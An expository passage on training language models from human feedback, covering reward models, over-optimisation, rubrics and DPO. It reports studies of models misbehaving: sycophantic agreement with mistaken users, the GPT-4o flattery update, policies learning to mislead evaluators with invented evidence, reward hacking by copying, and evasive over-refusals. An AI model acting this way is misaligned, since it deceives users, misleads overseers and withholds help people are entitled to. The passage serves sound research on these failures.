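Suppose the starting model writes answers X and Y equally often, and X scores 3 while Y scores 1. The best policy writes X 98% of the time if β is 0.5, 88% if β is 1 and 62% if β is 4. The probability of Y never reaches zero, however badly Y scores.

A pipeline built on comparisons therefore still contains a penalty, although no judge is involved in it. The penalty reduces the reward for a good answer as much as for a bad one if the policy has moved equally far towards both. According to Ziegler and colleagues, it keeps the answers varied and keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are still valid. In the story task, it also kept the text coherent, which the judges did not assess because they were told to judge only style.

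### Happy stories and copied summaries

In the story task, judges picked the happiest or the most vividly descriptive continuation of a passage from a book. With 5,000 labels, a majority of three people preferred the trained policy's continuation to the starting model's on 88% of passages for happiness and 86% for description. Using 20,000 labels gave no improvement over 5,000. The policy also beat one trained on the automatic sentiment measure on 77% of passages.

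Summarization needed more labels and worked less well. After training on 60,000 labels, judges preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news articles. These margins were suspiciously large, and the policy turned out to be copying, with 71% of its sentences for Reddit and 98% for news taken directly from the source. Using the first three sentences of the text as the summary did slightly better than the policy.

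Copying helps accuracy, because a copied sentence is usually true. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries of each kind and found 26 accurate for Reddit and 29 for news, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human summaries. They also suspected that judges working quickly checked for copying instead of accuracy, because copying is much easier to check. The instructions told judges to penalise false statements and didn't mention copying.

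The labelers also disagreed a lot. Two labelers picked the same one of four options 38% of the time for happy stories and 46% of the time for Reddit summaries, when random choice would give 25%. The researchers agreed with each other a little over 60% of the time. Some of this disagreement comes from the task itself, since one summary may be accurate and another more complete, and labelers have to decide which fault matters more.

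In an earlier version, Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers to score each answer from 1 to 10, which worked worse than comparisons. Two good labelers often used the scale differently, and their scores drifted as the policy improved and they got used to better text. If most scores were 7 or 8, a careless worker could also pass quality checks by always giving one of those. Scores had drifted the same way in the virtual dog experiment, and this drift is why the language-model work settled on comparisons. In tests with simulated judges, comparisons were almost as useful as exact scores.

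### The night the sign flipped

While reorganising their code, Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy was trained to produce the text that the reward model scored lowest. This would normally lead to gibberish, because the penalty for drifting from the original language model would become a bonus. But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty itself, which presumably cancelled the first reversal, and the text stayed fluent.

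The instructions for the happiness task told judges to rate sexually explicit text as strongly negative, however cheerful it was. The policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished. They suggested giving labelers a way to halt training when they see something wrong, like the cord in Toyota's factories that lets any worker stop the line.

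Judges chose other continuations over explicit ones, and each such choice lowered the reward model's score for explicit text, although nobody had labelled any text as forbidden. A reward model fitted only to judgments of which answer is better can therefore also identify what people like least, and a policy can be optimised towards low scores as easily as high ones.

### Punishing words directly

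In the same year, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, reduced unwanted text without any judge or reward. Language models of the time tended to get stuck. One continued a list of languages with "Spanish, Italian, Spanish, Italian" and then wrote "Portuguese" dozens of times. Ordinary training raises the probability of each word that a person actually wrote. Welleck and colleagues added a second term that lowers the probability of chosen bad words:

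loss = −log p(correct word) − α · Σ log(1 − p(bad word))

The sum runs over the bad words, and α sets how much they matter. A bad word adds more to the loss when the model gives it a higher probability. With α at 1, a bad word with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.3, one with 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with 0.01 adds almost nothing.

Simple rules determined which words counted as bad. During ordinary training, the bad words were all those that had already appeared in the text, except the correct next word. In a second stage of only 1,500 updates, the model wrote its own continuations of 100 words, and the loss penalised the words in any phrase that the model had already used.

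When the model always chose its most probable next word, the share of repeated four-word phrases fell from 44% to 6%. With a more elaborate search for probable text, it fell from 52% to 1.3%, close to the 0.6% in human writing. The model still predicted real text about as well as before. When Welleck and colleagues asked people to compare continuations, people preferred the new model's to the old one's 82% of the time.

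Direct punishment worked well against repetition because a program can detect it by matching words. A false summary may contain only ordinary words, each harmless elsewhere, so word matching could not identify which ones to penalise. The loss also cannot rank a dull but true sentence above a lively false one. *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) combined the method with reinforcement learning, but it also targeted repetition. Comparisons can cover faults that nobody knows how to define, but they require thousands of human decisions.

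### Closer supervision of the judges

Ziegler and colleagues blamed the copying mainly on poor label quality. For summaries, the best results had come from collecting labels while the policy trained, as in 2017, but this made it hard to notice bad labelling in time. They recommended working in batches, with each round collecting labels, training the reward model and then training the policy, whose answers would be labelled in the next round.

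In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) took this advice. They trained labelers with detailed instructions, answered their questions in a chat room and monitored how often the labelers agreed with the researchers. Labelers now chose between two summaries, so chance agreement would be 50%. They agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

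The dataset contained 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained on these comparisons beat the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that only imitated human summaries. Part of the gain came from the trained policies writing longer summaries, which can cover more. After correcting for length, summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter policy still won about 65% of the time. That policy also wrote good summaries of news articles without training on news.

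The reward model's scores depended on more than how much a summary copied from its source. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that it attributed actions to the wrong person, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. But the reward model was biased towards longer summaries. When a person improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the new version higher 63% of the time, while human judges preferred the new version 76% of the time.

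Each doubling of the data raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points, so going from 8,000 comparisons to 64,000 added little more than 3 points. Doubling the reward model's size added 1.8 points. Collecting the labels took thousands of hours, and Stiennon and colleagues were unable to run the obvious control, which was to have labelers spend the same time writing good summaries for a model to imitate. Their results therefore don't show that comparisons are the best use of a labeler's time.

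### InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, moved from single tasks to whatever customers asked of GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion parameters. Their method had three stages, which became the standard pattern:

1. About 40 contractors wrote model answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
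2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned from the rankings.
3. The policy trained on the reward model's score, with a KL penalty, using 31,000 prompts and no further labels.

A ranking of four answers gives 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36. The pairs overlap, so the saving is smaller than it looks. If A beats B and B beats C, the ranking already settles that A beats C. Nine answers have 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking contains at most 18.5 bits of information, about half of what 36 separate comparisons could. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted, learning the particular examples too closely. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step. They then shifted the scores so that the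 contractors' own answers averaged zero.

Contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Some of the improvement came from the first stage, in which the model learned to imitate the contractors' answers, but InstructGPT was still preferred 73% of the time to a model trained only that way. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard language tests, and Ouyang and colleagues largely fixed this by mixing in ordinary next-word training.

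Contractors who produced the training labels agreed with each other 73% of the time. If every pair had one right answer and people erred independently, each contractor would have erred on about 16% of pairs, compared with 5% to 10% for the Atari judges of 2018. Each comparison would then carry only 0.36 bits of information. Assuming one right answer is too strict for writing, where people may simply like different answers, but the reward model can't distinguish mistakes from differences in taste. It predicted the choices of the contractors whose labels trained it 72% of the time and those of other contractors 70% of the time, so it predicted a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor's choice did.

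Which answer counted as "better" also depended on the contractors' instructions. During training, contractors put helpfulness to the user first, but in the final evaluation they put truthfulness and harmlessness first. In that evaluation they still made absolute judgements, rating answers from 1 to 7 and ticking boxes for faults such as invented facts. At first they also flagged potentially harmful answers, but Ouyang and colleagues dropped this because contractors had to guess too much about how someone would use the text.

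### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

Reward models now have several uses besides supplying a reward. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists filtering training data and choosing among answers after training. The second use is called best-of-N sampling: a language model writes N answers, and the user sees only the one the reward model scores highest. The paper also notes reports that simpler methods often work better than a reward model. One such method is *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which trains the policy directly on preferred and rejected answers.

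The judge is often no longer a person. According to Malik and colleagues, the rankings used to train a reward model may come from people, automatic checks or other language models. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, includes a stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that collects no new human feedback. Instead, an existing open reward model scores every answer. The prompts come from a public dataset of human preferences, but the training does not use the preferences. People's judgements still matter to the extent that they went into the reward model, but nobody compares the new policy's answers while it trains, although the endless Pong rallies had shown why such comparisons are needed.

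The same recipe's reward model illustrates the missing zero point. On another dataset of human comparisons, it gave high positive scores to both the winning and the losing answers.

### Written rubrics

A second change is the return of absolute judgement through rubrics. A rubric lists what a good answer to a particular prompt should contain, and an AI judge checks one answer at a time against it. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommends that each item make sense on its own, that important items carry more weight, and that the list include "pitfalls", which are common or dangerous errors.

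*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) gives an example rubric for a report on common network failures. A key criterion is that the report describes several types of failure. Advice on prevention is optional, and incorrect technical explanations count as an error. A simple way to turn this rubric into a reward is to add up points. If the key criterion is worth 5, the optional one 1 and the error −3, a report that meets both criteria but contains the error gets 3.

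A pitfall is a plain punishment because it gives a response a negative mark for a named fault, however bad the alternatives were. Unlikelihood training could punish only faults that a program could find by matching words. Designers can now at least ask an AI judge to look for wrong explanations, so they can write down many faults that they once had to leave to comparisons.

Comparisons haven't disappeared from this method, but they have moved back a step. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) uses human preference pairs to train both the model that writes rubrics and the judge that applies them, in alternation:

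1. With the rubric writer fixed, the judge scores the two answers in a pair separately. It earns a reward when its scores put them in the order that people chose.
2. With the judge fixed, the rubric writer produces several rubrics for the same prompt. It earns a reward for those that lead the judge to the human order.

The finished system gives absolute scores, although people made only relative judgements. *RUBRIC-ARROW* contrasts this approach with earlier methods that used labels from leading language models throughout the judge's training.

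When a rubric omits a requirement, an answer that ignores it loses no points, and the judge has no second answer to show what the first left out. *C2* (2026) reports that 17 of 80 AI-written rubrics (21%) lacked an important requirement of the prompt. After training on preference pairs, the number was 8 (10%). Its authors checked the rubrics without knowing which model had written them. The exact rates are uncertain because the counts are small and the rubrics came from a fairly small model.

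*Rubricon* (2026) includes a sensible test of whether AI-written rubrics are good enough to use as a source of rewards. It trains a language model on 1,204 health questions using such rubrics, then scores the model's answers to 500 other questions against rubrics written by experts. The results favour using AI-written rubrics this way, because a model that had only learned their quirks should have scored badly on the expert rubrics, unless both kinds share the same gaps.

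The penalty for drifting is no longer universal either. The rubric experiments in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) switch it off and penalise length instead. The length penalty starts after 4,096 tokens and rises steadily to 0.5 at the limit of 8,192. *Rufus-Air* also deducts for length. Both deductions are for something a program can count, much like the missing full stop in 2019.

All of these recipes come from research groups and open projects. They show that training can run with few or no new human labels, but they don't show how much the companies behind the leading commercial models still rely on human judgments.

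### How accurate reward models are

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines a reward model's accuracy as the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. By 2025, the best models exceeded 95% on RewardBench, then the most popular test. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) called the test no longer relevant, both because scores were so high and because GPT-4 had decided the right answer for some of the harder prompts, which favoured reward models trained on GPT-4's own preferences.

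Newer tests are harder. Among the earlier reward models that *HelpSteer3-Preference* cites, the best on RM-Bench reached 70.1% overall but only 56.1% on its hard part, and the best on JudgeBench reached 64.3%. The paper's own reward models did better, and the table shows their scores on both tests. The table's figure for RewardBench 2 is the highest that Malik and colleagues list.

| Test | Score from guessing | Leading score |
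|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 50% | Above 95% |
| RM-Bench | 50% | 82.4% |
| JudgeBench | 50% | 73.7% |
| RewardBench 2 | 25% | 84.1% |

RewardBench 2 uses 1,865 prompts, most of which had not appeared in earlier tests. On most prompts, the reward model has to find the one good answer among four. The best model scored 98% on rejecting off-topic answers and 97% on safety, but only 66% when the prompt contained a precise instruction, such as avoiding a certain letter. The reward model that *Rufus-Air* relies on scored 78% overall and 50% on precise instructions. General-purpose language models acting as judges did about as well as specialised reward models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5%.

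Another part of the test uses questions with several right answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score "red" and "green" about equally, and both well above a wrong answer.

These scores date from 2025, and newer systems have probably passed some of them. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) still used RewardBench 2 to test AI judges. The scores are not comparable with the 72% for InstructGPT's reward model, because that figure measured agreement with people who often disagreed among themselves, while RewardBench 2 mostly uses questions with a right answer. However, for its 475 questions on factual accuracy, RewardBench 2 treated an answer as right or wrong when two language models independently agreed that it was.

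A reward model that scores high on a test may still train a policy poorly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* points out that tests use a fixed set of answers, while in training the reward model has to score whatever the current policy writes, which may look quite different. Malik and colleagues found that scores on their test predicted success in best-of-N sampling well, but predicted success in reinforcement learning less well. In reinforcement learning, the trained policy could turn out much worse if the reward model and the policy came from different families of language models, even when the reward model had ranked near the top of the test.

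## Since 2022: unintended behaviour in models trained on human approval

Training on human approval can go wrong in three places. A judge may choose the worse answer, as when people rewarded a robot gripper that only appeared to hold its object. The reward model may mispredict the judge's choice, usually on behaviour that the labels barely cover, as in the endless Pong rallies. And the optimiser, the procedure that searches for high-scoring answers, may search so hard that it selects an answer that scores highest only because of the reward model's errors. A developer who sees a bad answer needs to know which of these caused it, because each needs a different fix.

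| Source of the fault | What a careful check would find | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | The judge chose the bad answer | More time, expert help, a better question |
| Reward model | The judge would reject an answer that the reward model scores highly | More or fresher labels, a larger reward model |
| Optimiser | A lighter search with the same reward model gives better answers | Stopping earlier, staying closer to the starting model |

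Optimising harder against a reward model does damage only if the model has errors, and even large errors do little damage when the optimisation is light.

### Over-optimisation with a fixed judge

To see when optimisation starts to hurt, researchers have to measure the true quality of answers many times during training, which is expensive if people do the judging. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a "gold" reward model and treated its score as the true quality. They used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. The experiment had four steps:

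1. A language model writes pairs of answers, and the gold model labels the one it scores higher as better. This produced 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of which served as a test set.
2. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learn from these labels.
3. An optimiser looks for answers that score highly on a small reward model, either by picking the best of n samples or by reinforcement learning.
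4. The gold model scores the resulting answers.

The gold model's scores are always consistent and are correct by definition, so any loss of quality must come from the small reward model and the optimiser.

As the search went on, the small reward model's score kept rising while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. Agents trained on frozen reward models in Atari games had shown the same pattern. For best-of-n sampling, the gain in true quality closely followed

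gain = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and the model's ordinary ones. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The coefficient α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors eat into the improvement.

If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the gain peaks at 2.5 when d = α/(2β) = 5. It falls back to zero at d = 10, and any further optimisation produces answers worse than the model's original ones.

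| d | Samples per answer | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | About 150 | 1.6 |
| 3 | About 22,000 | 2.1 |
| 5 | About 200 billion | 2.5 |
| 10 | More than anyone could draw | 0 |

With these coefficients, nobody would reach the peak by sampling. Gao and colleagues' largest experiment used 60,000 samples, or a d of about 3.2. But a weaker reward model has a larger β. If β were 0.25, quality would peak at d = 2, after about 150 samples.

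Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data from up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. This is better evidence for the formula than a close fit to the data they used to choose it.

For reinforcement learning, they fitted a different curve, d(α − β log d), with its own coefficients. Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further from its starting point for the same gain, so the same d represents different amounts of optimisation in the two methods. The two methods behaved much more alike when optimisation was measured by the small reward model's score.

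Ordinary noise causes part of the loss. If a reward model's score is the true quality plus a random error, the highest-scoring answers score well partly because they are good and partly because the error favours them. When quality and error vary equally, only half of a gain in score is a gain in quality. This noise shrinks the improvement but doesn't reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to answers unlike any in the labelled data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may score length itself, and the optimiser will then produce answers far longer than any judge would want. They had seen this in other experiments with the same setup.

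### What more labels and larger reward models change

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Beyond that point, more comparisons raised the true quality and reduced over-optimisation. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so answer quality peaked at a greater distance and a higher level. A policy with 6 billion parameters wrote better answers before optimisation than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from it, but quality peaked at almost the same distance for both.

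The KL penalty acted like stopping training early. At any given distance from the original model, true quality was the same with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, looked for over-optimisation with real human labels. Crowdworkers chatted with language models and chose between two replies at each turn. The researchers split these comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a policy on one of the two reward models. The two models' scores for the policy agreed for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training scored the policy higher than the other model did, so the policy had begun to exploit errors specific to the model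 it was trained on. The test cannot detect errors that both models share, including any mistakes the crowdworkers made consistently.

None of this says how many comparisons a given amount of optimisation requires. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an upper limit:

gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, σ is the spread in true quality among answers, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If p is 0.01, 100,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.90σ, and a million allow 4.45σ. Collecting ten times as many labels raises the limit by about 14%. With 100,000 comparisons, letting the divergence grow past 7.6 cannot raise the limit, and it gives the optimiser more room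 to exploit errors.

The logarithm comes from treating optimisation as picking the best of many random draws. The highest of M values drawn from a bell curve keeps rising as M grows, but more and more slowly.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, one based on log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line explained 57%. The steeply diminishing returns are therefore more certain than the exact formula. The pattern also held when random noise reversed a third of the labels, mostly on close pairs.

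Collecting more labels averages out a judge's random errors, but not consistent ones. If people reliably prefer a certain kind of bad answer, more labels teach the reward model that preference more accurately. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their experiment is that it leaves out such mistakes, because its judge was always right.

### Agreement with the user's mistaken views

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to win approval in unwanted ways, above all by agreeing with users who are wrong. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five gave warmer feedback on a poem or an argument when the user claimed to like it. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude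 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer at the outset.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether human comparisons encourage models to agree with users, using 15,000 of the helpfulness comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 described each pair using 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more assertive. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature raised a reply's chance of winning with the others held constant. No feature shifted the chance by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's views consistently had one of the largest effects, but truthfulness also helped a reply win.

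The researchers then examined the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They wrote prompts based on 266 common misconceptions and prepared persuasive replies that agreed with the user. The reward model scored these above a bare correction 95% of the time. That comparison was lopsided, because each persuasive reply was the best of 4,096 attempts and the correction gave no reasons. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the persuasive replies, but for the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also chose the truth less reliably as the misconceptions got harder, even though they were not the users who held the mistaken belief.

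Another test examined the reward model separately from the optimiser. Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to be sycophantic, drew 4,096 replies to each of the hardest misconceptions and had the Claude 2 reward model pick one. About 75% of its picks were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth and chose from the same replies. Truthful replies were often available, so the fault lay in how the reward model scored them. The reward model picked truthful replies somewhat more often when the conversation it was shown began with a request for truthful answers.

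But the evidence against human comparisons is mixed. Sharma and colleagues measured three forms of sycophancy, and picking the best of up to 32 ordinary replies with the same reward model reduced two of them. Some forms increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but sycophancy was already present when that stage began, so earlier training must have contributed.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the role of comparisons with a stricter definition, which counted agreement as a fault only if the user's claim called for correction or doubt. An AI grader rated how far each reply agreed with the user, and in a check on 299 examples it matched the majority of human labellers 92% of the time. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the more agreeable reply won, minus the share in which the less agreeable reply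 won.

| Source of the comparisons | Gap over all claims | Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers (Bai and colleagues) | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on pairs of answers | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment, with judges from five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that people have only a weak preference for agreement, and that it often appears where agreement is appropriate. The averages support this, but the Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims does not look weak. It suggests that people who vote on answers to their own questions are poor judges of whether they are in the wrong. A small preference can also have a larger effect after training, because an optimiser selects for whatever raises the score. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not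 train models on these comparisons, so it is unknown how much larger the effect would be in this case.

### Persuasion without correctness

People who check an answer in a few minutes cannot catch every error, and training can select for the errors they miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this on two tasks. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a hard problem. The researchers, unlike the evaluators, knew the right answers. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, and ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes per program, which they could run. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before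 or after training.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used one reward model trained to imitate people's evaluations of answers and arguments, and another trained on Chatbot Arena comparisons. For programming, they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model. They instead rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because they had noticed that their evaluators mostly tried a couple of simple ones. In the table, a false positive is a wrong answer that an evaluator accepted as correct.

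| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | False positives before training | False positives after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, human evaluations | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena comparisons | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness hardly changed. After the model was trained on the human evaluations, the readers' verdicts were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. Carelessness doesn't explain the results, because the readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

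Before training, the reading model's mistakes were often easy to spot because it argued for one answer and ended with the other, or invented irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence, which included made-up statistics, was more convincing. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which even incorrect programs often passed.

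As with the gripper, none of this requires an intention to deceive. The problem also occurs without comparisons, since the reward for programming came from an automatic check that imitated what people look at.

Both models had about 7 billion parameters, and the time limits were short, so the figures don't carry over directly to expert reviewers or current systems. The experiment also raises doubts about one proposed remedy, a detector based on a model's internal activity. The detector had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' programming model.

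Bai and colleagues had found milder versions of the same problem in 2022. They told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, yet the workers often chose replies with web links that didn't work. The reward model also scored a detailed answer with wrong figures far above an honest "I don't know" in response to a question about US presidential elections. Anthropic's researchers had written both answers by hand, but the reward model had learned only from text by language models, so it may have failed partly because the examples were unfamiliar.

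### Evasive refusals

Bai and colleagues collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and, separately, about 44,000 for harmlessness. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked the model for assistance and chose the better of two replies. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into using toxic language or helping with something like a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful reply. Training then treated the less harmful reply as the better one.

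The two goals conflicted. A reward model trained mainly on one collection did much worse than chance on the other. Training on a mixture solved much of this, and larger reward models handled the mixture better. But *Constitutional AI* (2022), a follow-up from the same project, reports that the finished assistant often refused to answer controversial questions and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request. *Constitutional AI* attributes this to the crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests.

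Suppose a user asks for help with a robbery. One reply offers a plan, and the other says "I can't answer that." The crowdworker correctly marks the plan as more harmful, so the evasive reply wins. The pair doesn't include a reply that declines, explains why and offers to talk about the user's money troubles. Even if it did, that reply might not win, because a reply that says almost nothing is hard to beat on harmlessness alone.

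The fault lay in the question, which the judges answered as asked. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that having judges choose the more harmful reply steered conversations towards bad behaviour, which was useful for exploring it but probably not for teaching good behaviour. They recommend that judges choose the better reply instead. *Constitutional AI* set a different target for the assistant, which should still refuse unethical requests but always engage with the user and explain the refusal.

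Trainers often worry that punishment teaches a learner what to avoid but not what to do. These comparisons had the same effect on the assistant, although nobody gave it a negative mark.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

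The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways of using memory, fresher data and user feedback. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data had probably amplified the shift. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the same week, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

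A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is evaluative feedback, not a comparison, so the incident is poor evidence against comparisons, although people sometimes cite it as a failure of preference training in general. Comparisons may still have contributed. OpenAI did not say what its primary signal consisted of, and in trials with a small share of users it normally looks at side-by-side preferences as well as thumbs and usage. The trials of the new version suggested that users liked it.

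Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. The company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, its other tests looked good, and it released the model. Afterwards it promised to add such a test, to let behavioural problems block a release even when the metrics look good, and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. These measures address the problem of relying on users' immediate approval. A user who enjoys a flattering answer today may think differently about it a month later, and a button pressed straight after reading cannot record that.

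### Rubrics and user profiles in 2026

AI judges now often score answers, so a developer's wording can introduce a preference for agreement even when no human does the judging. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write rubrics for values such as empathy and supportiveness. The instructions did not mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony instructed the judge to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

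The researchers then trained a small language model on 20 such rubrics, one at a time, and on 20 rubrics that favoured the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, models trained on the first set agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% for the second. The gap was only 0.3 points after ten steps and grew throughout training. The final 3-point gap is modest, particularly since the researchers had picked values likely to produce one. With randomly picked values, the effect went in both directions. But for the chosen values, the rubric that emphasised the value produced more inappropriate agreement in all 20 pairs.

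OpenAI had also noticed that a model's memory of the user sometimes made sycophancy worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this on 14 models, using 3,298 messages that invited the model to agree with a doubtful claim. A one-paragraph profile of the user, placed just before the message, raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect.

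Without any profile, the models' rates ranged from 0.2% to 48%. Some models trained with human feedback almost never failed this test, so such training does not inevitably produce sycophancy. However, the messages and profiles were artificial, and the rates don't show how often the same models flatter real users.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving the profile out when a task calls for factual correction. For training, they suggest recruiting more representative judges and rebalancing comparisons so that responses that agree with a mistaken user don't win too often. They did not test these remedies.

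### Whether penalties would have done better

A penalty only helps if someone notices the fault. The readers who accepted about two thirds of the trained model's wrong answers would not have penalised those answers either. ChatGPT's users could penalise bad replies with a button, but someone who enjoys being flattered has no reason to press it. Penalties would not prevent over-optimisation either, because a reward model fitted to them also makes errors that an optimiser can exploit.

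Penalties could make evasiveness worse. If a trainer only penalises harmful replies, the safest policy is to refuse everything. Marking replies only as harmful or harmless also gives a bare refusal the same grade as a thoughtful one. A comparison can rank the thoughtful refusal higher if the two are paired and the judge also considers helpfulness.

Penalties are more promising for faults that a checker can define and detect, such as the repetition that unlikelihood training removed. Sycophancy is harder to define, because a penalty for agreeing with the user would also punish the model for agreeing when the user is right. To avoid this, the checker must determine whether the user's claim is true. Penalising visible signs of misconduct can also teach a model to hide them.

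None of these studies compared penalties with preferences directly, but Wen and colleagues did train models on actual correctness, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. These models gave more correct answers, and when they were wrong, they misled the evaluators far less often. The reward included no negative marks, so the improvement came from rewarding answers for being correct.

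## Since 2023: training directly on preferred and rejected answers

The InstructGPT recipe trains a reward model on comparisons, and the policy then writes new answers throughout training for the reward model to score. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model or sampling. Each comparison lowers the probability of the rejected answer, which is closer to punishment than anything in the earlier recipe, although the judge still says only which answer is better.

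### Writing the reward in terms of the policy

The derivation starts from the KL-penalised objective that Ziegler and colleagues used. As before, π is the policy, ρ is the starting model and β is the strength of the penalty. The formula for the best policy becomes an equation once a total, Z(x), divides it so that the probabilities sum to one:

π(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Calculating Z(x) would mean adding up a term for every possible answer to the prompt x, which is hopeless for a language model. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

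r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

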